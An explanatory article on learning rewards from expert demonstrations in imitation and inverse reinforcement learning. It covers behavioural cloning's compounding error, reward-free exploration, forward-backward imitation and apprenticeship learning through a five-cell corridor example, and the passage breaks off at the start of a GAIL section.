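# Learning reward by comparing agent experience with expert demonstrations

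## The problem and the basic loop

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from recordings of an expert, without receiving a score for its own attempts. For example, a robot may have only fifty recordings of a person putting a bowl on a shelf to show it what the task is. One family of methods lets the system act by itself, compares the results with the recordings, and uses their similarity as the score. Most of these methods come from robotics and control, and researchers applied the idea to language models in 2025 and 2026.

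The methods described here use reinforcement learning, in which an agent (the system that acts) tries things out, receives a number called a reward at each step, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. A programmer usually writes the formula for the reward, but these methods have to derive it from recordings of the expert.

### Why the reward is missing

An instruction like "drive well" is hard to express mathematically, as *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes. Engineers often keep adjusting a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Demonstrating the task can be much easier. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) give the example of robotic grasping, which is simple to demonstrate but hard to design a good reward for. Even a correct reward can be too sparse to be practical,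 as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) mention in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A robot that earns a point only once a bowl is on the shelf may try for a very long time before it earns one.

Behavioural cloning, the obvious way to learn a task from an expert, trains an agent to copy the expert's actions. It takes little compute and needs no practice in the environment, and roboticists still use it widely. Its weakness is that when the agent makes small mistakes, it has to carry on from wherever they have put it.

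### A corridor with five cells

An agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, and an observer records its position at six time steps. The cell it occupies is its *state*. At each step it can move left, move right or stay; these are its *actions*. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, which may be random, giving each action a probability. The *reward* is a number for each state or state-action pair that measures how good it is to be in that state or to take that action there. In imitation learning, the true reward exists, but the agent never sees it.

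A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of the expert's states, with or without the actions. The expert in the corridor visits 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4. People often record demonstrations by steering the robot themselves, but the expert can also be a hand-written controller or a trained policy (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). Recordings without actions are useful because actions can be hard or impossible to capture. A slow robot can also use them to learn from a fast one, since it can try to pass through the same states even though it cannot repeat the same actions (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Learning from Observation*).

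Two agents now try the corridor. Agent A visits cells 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, so it starts correctly but stops halfway. Agent B visits cells 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and never gets past cell 1. Dividing each agent's visit counts by six gives the share of time it spends in each cell.

| Cell | Expert | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
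| 4 | 2/6 | 0 | 0 |

Each column is an *occupancy measure*, the distribution that gives how often a policy visits each state. The fuller version counts pairs of state and action. The columns keep no trace of order (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 would give the same figures as agent B), and for computing total reward none is needed. Write T for the number of steps, the *horizon*, and ρ(s, a) for the share of time that policy π spends in state s taking action a. The expected total reward, or *expected return*, is then

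V(π) = T × Σ ρ(s, a) · r(s, a),

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and action. The return is T times the average reward, with the occupancy measure supplying the weights. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use the same identity with costs in place of rewards. Other works treat tasks without a fixed end and give later steps less weight, which changes the scale of ρ and leaves the idea intact.

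Suppose the unseen reward is 1 for every step spent in cell 4. The expert's return is then 6 × 2/6 = 2, and both agents get 0. If the reward is instead the number of the cell, the expert gets 14, agent A gets 9 and agent B gets 3. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures success by the *imitation gap*, which is the expert's expected return minus the agent's. The gap is 2 for both agents under the first reward, and 5 for A and 11 for B under the second.

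The gap therefore depends on a reward that nobody has written down. Subtracting one return from the other gives T × Σ (ρ of the expert − ρ of the agent) · r, so if the two occupancy measures are the same, the gap is zero whatever the reward is. If they differ, the difference limits how large the gap can be. For rewards between 0 and 1 that depend only on the cell, agent A can fall behind the expert by at most 3 (when cells 3 and 4 have reward 1 and the others 0), and agent B by at most 4 (when cells 2, 3 and 4 have reward 1 and the others 0). A system can calculate both limits without knowing the true reward, which is the main reason for comparing visits. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, add that, for policies that stay the same over time, each occupancy measure over states and actions belongs to exactly one policy, so an agent that matched the expert's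 occupancy measure exactly would act as the expert does.

### How small errors compound

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to fit a policy to the expert's recorded state-action pairs, typically by maximising the probability of the recorded actions. It does not use the occupancy measure. In the corridor, it would learn to move right in cells 0 to 3 and stay in cell 4. This works well even if the agent occasionally slips back a cell, because the demonstrations include every cell.

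Suppose the wall at cell 2 now has a door to a storeroom that the expert never entered, so the recordings contain no example for it. Suppose also that the cloned policy errs with probability ε at each step along the expert's path, and that an error traps the agent in the storeroom for the rest of the task. If each of the T steps earns a reward of at most 1, an error at the first step loses up to T, an error at the second up to T − 1, and so on, so the expected loss is at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2. With ε at one in a thousand, this limit is about 5 for a hundred steps and about 20 for two hundred. Doubling the length of the task therefore roughly quadruples the limit, whereas an agent that returned to the path after one wasted step per error would lose only 0.1 over a hundred steps and 0.2 over two hundred.

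This is *compounding error*. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound that grows with the square of the horizon T. As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell restate it, a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states has a total cost at most T²ε above the expert's, and in some problems the excess does grow that fast. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) describes how one unfamiliar state causes a larger error, which leads to even less familiar states. The initial error can come from a network too small for the task, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors or, as Santana stresses, the human expert's own overshoots and hesitations.

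Later results have made it less clear how bad the problem is in general. Foster and colleagues studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy for giving the expert's actions low probability. They showed that if the expert is deterministic and one policy serves for all time steps, the reward lost grows only linearly with the horizon, not quadratically, and need not grow at all if the total reward has a fixed ceiling. The proof assumes that the agent can represent the expert's policy. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance did not deteriorate over longer tasks.

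Imitation is harder with continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint. No learner reproduces a real number exactly, so counting its errors is no longer useful. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that if the imitating policy is smooth and deterministic, the error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the expert is also smooth and deterministic and disturbances die out by themselves. In their simulation of one such system, random controls ended up doing better than any of the learned policies. Sufficiently varied expert data avoids this problem, and more complex policies can reduce it.

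Robot builders had already found one of those remedies through practice: they train policies to predict a sequence of several actions at once and then carry it out. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested why this helps, using 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The human's action was easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier, and policies that acted on such delayed observations did as well as those that executed whole sequences. Predicting sequences also helps partly by reducing compounding error. Cloning is thus more competitive than the quadratic bound alone would suggest, and any method that requires practice in the environment has to perform well enough to justify the extra interaction.

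### What acting in the environment adds

A cloned policy fails in states missing from the expert's demonstrations because it has no training there. One remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which the agent acts under its current policy, the expert supplies the right action for each state the agent reached, and the agent trains again on all the data so far. Ross and colleagues proved that the loss grows in proportion to the horizon, provided that the expert can recover from any of the agent's mistakes with little added loss. DAgger beat plain cloning in tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. However, it needs an expert available throughout training, which can be expensive or impossible.

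Methods that learn from resemblance need no further help from the expert. The recordings stay fixed, and the agent receives a score in the states it reaches by itself. *SQIL* (Reddy, 2019) is the simplest version. It gives a reward of 1 for taking the demonstrated action in a demonstrated state and 0 for everything else. In the storeroom, every step earns 0, but the door back to cell 2 leads to steps that earn 1. The agent therefore learns to leave by trial and error, though no one demonstrated how. It also learns to avoid entering the storeroom, since doing so reduces its future reward. Cloning treats each step as a separate prediction, so it ignores the later effects of entering or leaving.

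The solution depends on the agent acting in the environment as well as on the reward. The exponential lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues applies to every method that learns from expert data alone, including those that infer a reward but never try anything out. Recordings of a competent expert contain little information about how the environment responds to an incompetent agent. Practice can supply that information, but not if the agent never finds a way back from its mistakes or if none exists.

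Interaction may help in a different way when the agent's network is too small to copy the expert. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, studied agents that can query the expert in the states they reach. Such an agent only needs to represent the expert's value function, which gives the total reward to expect after each action. In several natural settings, this is much easier than representing the expert's policy. They also proved that fixed recordings do not give the same advantage without stronger assumptions. Their result applies to agents that can query the expert, so it does not carry over directly to agents that have only a resemblance score.

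### The loop

Learning from resemblance has four steps, here with agent A as the starting point.

1. **Gather experience.** The agent acts in the environment and records its states, actions and outcomes: 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2.
2. **Compare it with the demonstrations.** Set against the expert's column, agent A spends 3/6 too much of its time in cell 2, 1/6 too little in cell 3 and 2/6 too little in cell 4.
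3. **Turn resemblance into reward.** A crude rule pays 1 in every cell that the expert visits more often than the agent does, and 0 elsewhere. Cells 3 and 4 now pay.
4. **Update the policy.** The agent uses reinforcement learning to collect more of this reward.

One round is not enough, because any route that goes straight to cell 3 and then stays in cells 3 and 4 earns the maximum reward of 3. The agent may therefore settle on 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3. A new comparison shows that the agent spends half of its time in cell 3, while the expert spends a sixth, and that the agent never visits cell 4. In the second round, only cell 4 gives a reward, so the single best route is the expert's, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4.

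Xu and colleagues analyse a more cautious version of this procedure. They choose the reward, within fixed limits, that gives the expert the largest lead over the current agent, and they penalise each policy update for moving far from the previous policy. The penalty matters in larger problems, where an agent that switched fully to the best policy for each new reward could oscillate as the reward changed.

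The methods differ most in how they compare expert and agent data. Some train a classifier to tell the two apart, some measure how far one set of visits must move to match the other, and some first fit a model to the demonstrations and use it to score new experience. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older name for inferring a reward under which the expert's behaviour is good, mostly follows the same loop. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as repeating two coupled steps. The textbook also warns that many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal, so a reward that reproduces the expert's path may not be the expert's own.

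### Exploring once or in rounds

The order of the steps can vary. In adversarial methods, which are built around a classifier or a reward that keeps changing, the agent acts, the reward changes, the policy changes, and the agent acts again. Ho and Ermon's method works this way. SQIL also keeps gathering experience, but its rule for the reward never changes. Both approaches require a great deal of practice, which takes computing time in simulation and can be dangerous on a physical robot.

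In other variants, the agent first explores the environment once, without any reward, and records its experience. The system then compares this experience with the demonstrations and computes a policy without any further acting. Burnwal and colleagues list such data on the agent's own states and actions as a requirement for learning offline from demonstrations that show only states. The data is needed to work out which actions lead to the states the expert reached.

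A store made in advance can serve many tasks, but its contents limit all of them. Suppose it held only the runs of agents A and B. The comparison would correctly rate A as closer to the expert. But neither agent moved right from cell 2, so the store would have no record of how to reach cell 3, and no choice of reward could make up for the missing step.

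## Exploring before any reward is known

An agent that gathers all its experience before it has a task must decide what to try without knowing what experience the task will require. Researchers have mostly studied this problem with robots and simulated bodies, though language agents have begun to explore without rewards too.

### Following a series of photographs

In *Zero-Shot Visual Imitation*, Pathak, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2018) let robots explore first and then showed them tasks as series of images. "Zero-shot" here means the robot never receives the expert's actions, in training or in the demonstration. One experiment used data from about 60,000 actions in which a Baxter robot picked a random point on a rope and moved it a random distance in a random direction. Each record holds the action and the images before and after it.

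They trained a *goal-conditioned policy* on these records, a network that takes the current image and a goal image and outputs actions leading from one to the other. This training needs no separate labeling, because any image the robot reached during exploration can serve as a goal, and the actions it took on the way are a correct answer.

The recorded actions are often not the only correct ones. A wheeled robot stuck in a corner ends up in the same place whether it turns or drives forward, but ordinary supervised learning penalises the network for choosing one when the record contains the other. The *forward consistency loss* reduces this problem. A second network, the forward model, predicts the next image from the current image and an action. The loss includes the squared distance between the image predicted for the chosen action and the image that really followed, so an unrecorded action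 with the right result is penalised less than one with the wrong result. The complete loss also includes the forward model's own prediction error and the usual penalty for departing from the recorded action.

The robot imitates the demonstration one image at a time. It tries to reach the scene in the first image, uses a separate classifier to check whether it is close enough, and then moves on to the next image. This check is the only comparison with the expert, and the system never computes a reward.

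The robot tied a knot from photographs in 60% of attempts, although its random pulling had never produced one. A version trained only to predict actions succeeded in 36%, and one that used the forward model to improve its image features, but not to judge actions, succeeded in 44%. Each figure has a margin of about ten points, so the advantage over the first version is more certain than that over the second. In another experiment, a TurtleBot collected 230,000 records on two floors of an academic building and was then tested on an unfamiliar floor. Given one photograph of a place in the same room but out of view from its starting point, it reached that place in six of eight runs, compared with four without the forward consistency loss. It could also follow longer routes when given every fifth image, but three extra runs under different lighting all failed.

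Pathak and colleagues then tested how much the method of exploration matters, using the simulated 3D mazes of VizDoom. One agent had explored at random, while another had received an internal bonus for reaching situations it predicted badly (such bonuses can also help an agent outperform its expert). On the familiar map, the curious agent covered a median of 78% of the demonstrated route and the random agent covered 69%. On a new map with new wall textures, they covered 47% and 39%. The TurtleBot had explored at random and had almost never passed from one room to another, so it could not reach a place photographed in another room unless someone supplied images of the way there.

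### A guarantee that covers every reward

Curiosity improves coverage but doesn't guarantee that the agent has seen enough. In *reward-free exploration*, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2020, how much is enough depends on the tasks that might follow. The agent explores for a number of episodes of T steps each, then uses the recorded data to estimate how likely each next state is after each action. These estimates form a model of the environment. For any reward, a computer can then find the best policy within this model without the agent acting again.

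*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all reward functions at once, the policy that is best in the model earns at most ε less in the real environment than the best policy there. Because this guarantee holds for every reward function, it also holds for one later derived from demonstrations.

The RF-UCRL algorithm keeps an upper limit on the model's error in predicting future reward from each state and action. The limit starts at its maximum and falls as the agent tries the action more often. It also includes the limits for the states that may follow, and in each episode the agent heads for where the limit is largest. In the corridor, if the agent had never moved right from cell 3, that action would still have the maximum limit. This would raise the limits in cells 2, 1 and 0, leading the agent towards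 the untried move. Exploration ends when the limit at the starting state falls to ε/2.

For N states and K actions, Kaufmann and colleagues proved that this takes on the order of

(N K T⁴ / ε²) × (N + log(1/δ))

episodes. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number, and doubling the length of the task multiplies it by sixteen. A later algorithm, RF-Express, reduced the power of T from four to three.

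### Imitation inside the learned model

Xu, Li and colleagues connected this guarantee to imitation in *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* (2023). For any policy, the total difference between its occupancy measures in the learned model and in the real environment equals the largest difference between its returns in the two, over all rewards between −1 and 1. This follows from the same reasoning that gave the limits for agents A and B. A model that predicts returns accurately for every reward therefore also predicts every policy's visits accurately. The system can then run the whole loop of comparing, changing the reward and updating the policy inside the model instead of the real environment.

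Xu and colleagues showed that the imitation gap is at most twice the error in estimating the expert's occupancy measure, plus twice the model's error, plus the optimisation error.

The MB-TAIL algorithm also reduces the first of these errors. It splits the demonstrations into two halves and clones the expert from one of them. If the expert is deterministic, the clone acts exactly as the expert would in every state that this half contains, so running the clone in the environment produces more expert-like experience without more demonstrations. The algorithm keeps the runs that stay within these states and uses the second half of the demonstrations to estimate everything else. The clone can run only after the expert has provided the data, so most but not all of the exploration happens beforehand.

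The table gives the number of demonstrations and practice episodes that are enough to reach an imitation gap of ε, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Online apprenticeship learning is an earlier method that changes its reward while the agent practises.

| Method | Demonstrations | Practice episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | T² N / ε | 0 |
| Online apprenticeship learning | T² N / ε² | T⁴ N² K / ε² |
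| MB-TAIL | T^(3/2) N / ε | T³ N² K / ε² |

MB-TAIL needs fewer demonstrations than cloning by a factor of √T, which is ten for a task of a hundred steps. But it can need many practice episodes. For a corridor with five cells, three actions, six steps and an ε near 1, the last formula gives about 16,000. The bound has to hold for the worst environment of that size, including one where results are random and the rules differ at each step, so most tasks should need fewer. In a small simulated test with 100 demonstrations, MB-TAIL had a smaller gap than online apprenticeship learning after the same amount of practice. Xu and colleagues also replaced N with a smaller number of groups of equivalent states, but the agent has to know the grouping in advance. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) combines a learned model with the more common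 arrangement, in which the reward keeps changing as the agent interacts.

Preparing for every possible reward is wasteful if the expert can rule some out. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022), the agent can ask the expert which action to take while it explores. In the paper's example, several paths lead to different objects. The expert may recommend the path to a carrot despite preferring a treasure, because the treasure is very hard to reach. The agent can therefore infer little about the reward from this advice until it has learned how difficult each path is.

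The AceIRL algorithm keeps track of which rewards would make the observed expert optimal and explores where its uncertainty about them matters most. For rewards between 0 and 1, it needs at most on the order of T⁵NK/ε² samples, which matches the bound for uniform sampling by a learner that can test any state and action on request. A second bound can be lower, and it improves when the best action is clearly better than the alternatives.

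In the simulated version of the paths example, AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples to reach a fixed standard, while random exploration needed 17,800. A simpler version of AceIRL that tried to reduce uncertainty about all policies needed 24,200, so systematic exploration beat random exploration only when it focused on policies that might be optimal. AceIRL's advantage also depended on revising the exploration plan often, and it largely disappeared in two of three smaller test problems.

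### How forward-backward representations work

A table of states doesn't work when each state is the posture and speed of a whole body. *Forward-backward representations* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) replace the table with neural networks that learn from exploration data and can then retrieve a policy for a new reward almost immediately. Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues used them for imitation in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (2024). A behaviour foundation model is a network trained in advance, without a task, to produce many different policies in one environment. Their imitation method has four steps.

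1. **Count future visits.** The *successor measure* M(s, a, s′) adds up the probabilities of being in state s′ at each later step, after starting in s, taking action a and then following a given policy. It gives less weight to later steps. It is an occupancy measure for a single starting point, except that it gives a total and not a share. The value of an action under a reward r is then Σ M(s, a, s′) · r(s′), summed over all s′.

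2. **Factorise the count.** Write μ(s′) for the share of the exploration data in state s′. For a policy labelled by a list of numbers z, two networks F and B learn to satisfy M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × μ(s′). Both networks output a list as long as z, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. F describes where the policy leads from s, and B describes s′ as a destination.

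3. **Compress the reward.** Putting this product into the formula for value gives F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r = Σ μ(s′) · r(s′) · B(s′). The reward affects the value only through this one short list.

4. **Choose actions.** The policy labelled z always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. If z equals z_r, this is the action with the highest value under r, so the policy is optimal for r. The result is exact only if the factorisation is exact.

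No expert has appeared so far. When a demonstration arrives, the simplest method sets z to the average of B(s) over the demonstrated states. Write ρ_E(s) for the share of time the expert spends in state s. Then

z = Σ ρ_E(s) · B(s) = Σ μ(s) · [ρ_E(s) / μ(s)] · B(s),

which is the z_r of step 3 with the reward r(s) = ρ_E(s) / μ(s). Averaging B over the demonstration is therefore the same as rewarding each state by the expert's frequency divided by the explorer's, and then looking up the policy that collects most of that reward. The system needs no further training, and it needs the expert's states but not the actions.

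In the corridor, let B(s) be a list of five numbers with a 1 in the position for cell s and 0 elsewhere. The average of B over the demonstration 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 is the expert's column of visits, with 1/6 for cells 0 to 3 and 2/6 for cell 4. If the explorer spent a fifth of its time in each cell, the reward is 5/6 in cells 0 to 3 and 5/3 in cell 4. The best policy is to go straight to cell 4 and stay there, as the expert did.

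The reward also depends on the explorer's habits, because it is divided by how often the explorer visited each cell. Suppose the explorer often got stuck at the far wall and spent 6/10 of its time in cell 4 and 1/10 in each other cell. The same demonstration then gives a reward of 5/3 in cells 0 to 3 and 5/9 in cell 4, so the best policy avoids the cell where the expert finished.

Pirotta and colleagues tested the method on 21 tasks in four simulated environments, with one demonstration per task. The exploration data came from an agent that sought out novelty. Averaging B achieved 69% of the expert's return, compared with 31% for behavioural cloning and 70% for the best conventional method, an offline relative of SQIL. The conventional method needed about seven hours of training for each demonstration, while averaging B took less than five seconds. These times exclude the training done in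 advance, which is worthwhile only if many tasks in the same environment follow. Because the factorisation is imperfect, even unlimited demonstrations might not lead to the best policy.

### An expert who pauses

The formula for z ignores the order of the demonstrated states, and more time spent in a state raises its reward. Suppose the expert stops halfway along the corridor to look around and visits 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4. Cell 2 accounts for half of the eight time steps and every other cell for one eighth. With uniform exploration, the reward is 5/2 in cell 2 and 5/8 everywhere else.

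An agent that maximises this reward goes to cell 2 and stays there. Over eight steps it collects 16.25, compared with 12.5 for the expert's path. But if the true reward is 1 for each step in cell 4, the expert gets 1 and the agent gets 0. For its first six steps, the agent follows the same route as agent A.

Small changes to the formula do not help. Pirotta and colleagues also tried dividing the expert's frequency by the sum of both frequencies. This narrows the difference, but cell 2 still scores highest, at 5/7 against 5/13. They suggest training on pairs of successive states to restore some of the order, which they did not need to do because their states already included speeds. But in the corridor, staying in cell 2 accounts for three of the expert's seven transitions, and each other transition occurs once. If the explorer covered all transitions equally, staying in cell 2 would still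 score three times as much as any other transition.

The loop that alternates between comparison and policy update would correct this problem. After the first round, the agent would be spending more time in cell 2 than the expert and none in cells 3 and 4, so those two cells would start to carry reward. A reward computed once from stored frequencies is never corrected in this way. Another method that Pirotta and colleagues tested does compare the policy's predicted visits with the expert's, by searching for the z whose average features match. In principle this handles the pause better, but it reached only 51% of the expert's return in the main experiments, less than simple averaging. A deterministic rule that depends only on the current cell also cannot copy the pause, because it either leaves cell 2 at once or stays there for good.

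Following the demonstration as a sequence works better here. At each step, the system sets z to B of a state slightly further along the expert's path, so the target stays in cell 2 during the pause and then moves on. This version achieved 77% of the expert's return in the main experiments. The researchers also tested it on a simulated walker with sequences of yoga poses, each held for 100 steps, which no single fixed policy could reproduce. It scored 49.5, close to the 50.8 scored by a specialised goal-reaching method. But it can only copy one recording, and it has no target once the recording ends.

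### Allowing for how hard a state is to reach

*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) raises a related objection to the frequency rule. It argues that matching the expert's visits is not enough to identify what the expert wants, because some states are easy to visit by accident. It proves that forward-backward imitation can therefore systematically misidentify the expert's policy.

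Their method, CIRL, assumes that a goal state can summarise the task. During training the agent sets itself goals that it has seldom visited, practises reaching them, and learns to guess the goal behind a trajectory. It uses no demonstrations or rewards at this stage. The probability of goal g given a demonstration is proportional to

p(g) × exp(reward collected for g) / Z_g,

where p(g) is the probability of the goal beforehand. The *partition function* Z_g adds up the exponentiated reward over all possible trajectories, weighted by how readily the environment produces them. It is large for goals that an aimless agent would often reach, so arriving at such a goal counts for less.

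A run through the corridor without pausing visits cells 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 once each. After uniform exploration, the frequency rule gives each cell a reward of 1, so all policies score the same. However, an agent moving at random has a probability of only 1/81 of reaching cell 4 in four moves, so Z is smallest for cell 4 and the inference correctly favours it.

The correction helps less with the pausing expert. Suppose all goals are equally likely beforehand and each step in the goal cell earns 1. Without Z, four visits to cell 2 against one to cell 4 favour cell 2 by about 20 to 1. Including Z for a random walk of the same length reduces this to about 5 to 1, still in favour of cell 2. The model assumes that the expert heads for the goal fairly efficiently, and a pause on the way contradicts that.

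Wantlin and colleagues report that CIRL outperformed earlier zero-shot imitation methods on both goal-reaching tasks and standard control tasks with other rewards. Tasks that no single state can describe, such as cooking a recipe, would need a richer definition of the state or a series of goals.

### Places the explorer never reached

All these calculations assume that the explorer has visited every state the expert uses. If the explorer had divided its time equally among cells 0 to 3 and never entered cell 4, the reward for the original demonstration would be (1/6) / (1/4) = 2/3 in each of cells 0 to 3. In cell 4 it would be undefined, because the calculation divides 2/6 by zero.

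If the system leaves cell 4 out, the remaining cells all give the same reward. Agent A, agent B and an agent that never moves from cell 0 all collect a total of 4 over six steps, so the demonstration no longer distinguishes between them. A neural network would still return a value for B in cell 4, but the training data would not make that value meaningful. Setting a large reward for cell 4 by hand would not supply the missing move from cell 3 either. RF-UCRL would have kept exploring here, but it counts visits to each state and action, which is impossible for a body with hundreds of continuous measurements.

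*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) explains that a simulated human body is unstable and that unguided exploration is unlikely to produce useful movement. When the data covers too little, forward-backward models tend to collapse into a few policies that do badly on the tasks people care about.

Their remedy, FB-CPR, adds human data to the exploration. It uses 8,902 motion-capture recordings, about 29 hours in total, which show body positions but not actions. The system turns each recording into a z by averaging B, as before. It then trains a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes recorded states from the agent's states for a given z, and rewards policies for producing states that look recorded. The agent keeps acting during training, for 30 million steps. Strictly speaking, exploration no longer comes before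 the expert data, because the recordings influence where the agent goes, although the particular task remains unknown until later.

The trained FB-CPR model followed 83% of motions not seen in training. On 45 tasks defined by rewards, it achieved 61% of the performance of TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trained separately on each task. Fifty human evaluators judged that the two succeeded about equally often on these tasks, but rated FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. FB-CPR did worse on movements very different from the recordings, such as those on the ground.

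Tirinzoni and colleagues also trained a forward-backward method only on the stored data from all 30 million steps of this experience, without the discriminator. It performed substantially worse, so wide coverage is not enough by itself. However, the experiment does not separate the benefits of continued acting and the human recordings.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, transferred the approach to a physical Unitree G1 humanoid robot. They trained the policy in simulation on 40 recordings, each several minutes long, and varied masses, friction and other physical properties so that it would tolerate differences between simulation and reality. They also penalised movements that could damage the robot. Compared with an idealised version with full information and no such variation, the model did 2.5% worse at following motions, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse on tasks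 defined by rewards. To follow a motion, the model averages B over a short window that moves along the recording, so a long pause early on does not dominate the rest.

The physical robot danced, walked, reached target poses and got up after people pulled it down. These were demonstrations on selected tasks, without success rates. When the researchers attached a 4 kg weight to its torso, the robot lost its balance within five seconds while standing on one leg. They then searched in simulation for a better z, without retraining the networks, and the robot stayed up for more than 15 seconds. Li and colleagues note that what the robot can do still depends on the motions used in training. The explorer's route limited the agent in the corridor in a similar way.

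## Rewards from a classifier that tells agent and expert apart

The reward in adversarial methods changes with the agent's behaviour, unlike a reward computed once from stored visits. Most of these methods, including FB-CPR, compute it with a discriminator. The approach developed from an older method that compares averages.

### Matching averages

Engineers can often list what matters in a task without knowing how much each item matters. In driving, the list might include collisions, lane choice and leaving the road. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned each item into a *feature*, a number between 0 and 1 for every state, and assumed that the unseen reward is a weighted sum of the features. If φ(s) is the list of features in state s and w is the list of unknown weights, the reward is r(s) = w · φ(s).

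Let μ(π) be the list of feature totals that policy π collects on average in an episode, and μ_E the expert's list. The expected return is then w · μ(π). Since a dot product cannot be larger than the product of the two lengths,

|V(expert) − V(π)| = |w · (μ_E − μ(π))| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If w has length at most 1 and the two lists of totals are within ε of each other, the agent's return is within ε of the expert's, whatever the weights are. If the totals are equal, so are the returns.

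With one feature per cell of the corridor, each feature's total is the number of visits to that cell. The totals are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 for the expert and 1, 1, 4, 0, 0 for agent A. The difference is 0, 0, −3, 1, 2, which has length √14, so agent A's total reward can be at most about 3.7 below the expert's under any weights of length 1. This guarantee depends on the choice of features. If the only feature were "in cell 0 or cell 1", the expert and agent A would both have a total of 2, and agent A would count as a perfect match.

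Abbeel and Ng's loop works as follows.

1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is ε or less.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Starting from agent A, the weights are proportional to 0, 0, −3, 1, 2. Before scaling, an agent that stays in cells 0 and 1 gets a total reward of 0. The expert's route loses 3 in cell 2 but then gains 1 + 2 + 2, for a total of 2, the most any route can get. The loop therefore finds the expert's route in one round. The cruder rule, which gave a reward of 1 for every under-visited cell, needed two rounds because it ignored the size of each difference.

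Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the number of features and to 1/ε². The method produces a collection of policies, and an engineer can choose one, or the agent can pick one at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that bring the average totals close to the expert's.

They tested the loop on a simulated motorway with five driving styles, each demonstrated for two minutes. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible. Collisions took up about 12% of the demonstration and 13% of the learned policy's driving, and the learned reward weight on collisions was positive. In the "nice" style, the demonstrator and the learned policy both avoided almost all collisions, and the weight was negative. The method thus copied whatever preference the demonstration showed. These results are mainly qualitative, since there was no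 true reward to measure against and the researchers chose each policy by inspection. The learned weights may also differ from the expert's own.

Step 2 is the same calculation as training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest margin. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay comparing this method with a later proposal, describes the whole loop as repeated classification. In each round, a classifier separates the expert from every policy found so far, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert.

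### A game between policy and reward

The same idea can take the form of a game. One player chooses a reward that makes the expert look as much better than the agent as possible, and the other chooses a policy that makes this lead as small as possible:

minimise over π, maximise over r in R: V_r(expert) − V_r(π).

R is the set of permitted rewards, and V_r is the expected return under r. If the largest lead is zero, the agent does at least as well as the expert under every reward in R. The choice of R therefore determines what it means for the agent to resemble the expert. This is why agent A's limit was 3 for cell rewards between 0 and 1 but about 3.7 for weights of length 1.

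A small R makes the game easy to solve but may contain no reward that explains the expert's behaviour. Ho and Ermon tested two methods limited to weighted sums of fixed features on a simulated four-legged robot, and both scored below a policy that moved at random. If every reward is allowed, the agent has to reproduce the recorded frequencies exactly, even though a few recordings leave out most of the states that a competent agent might enter. Ho and Ermon therefore allowed a very wide range of rewards but penalised some of them according to the expert data. With their choice of penalty, finding the best reward is the same problem as training a classifier.

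### The discriminator in GAIL

The resulting method is generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. For each state-action pair, its discriminator D outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon's own formulas use the opposite labels, with high values for the agent.) Training maximises

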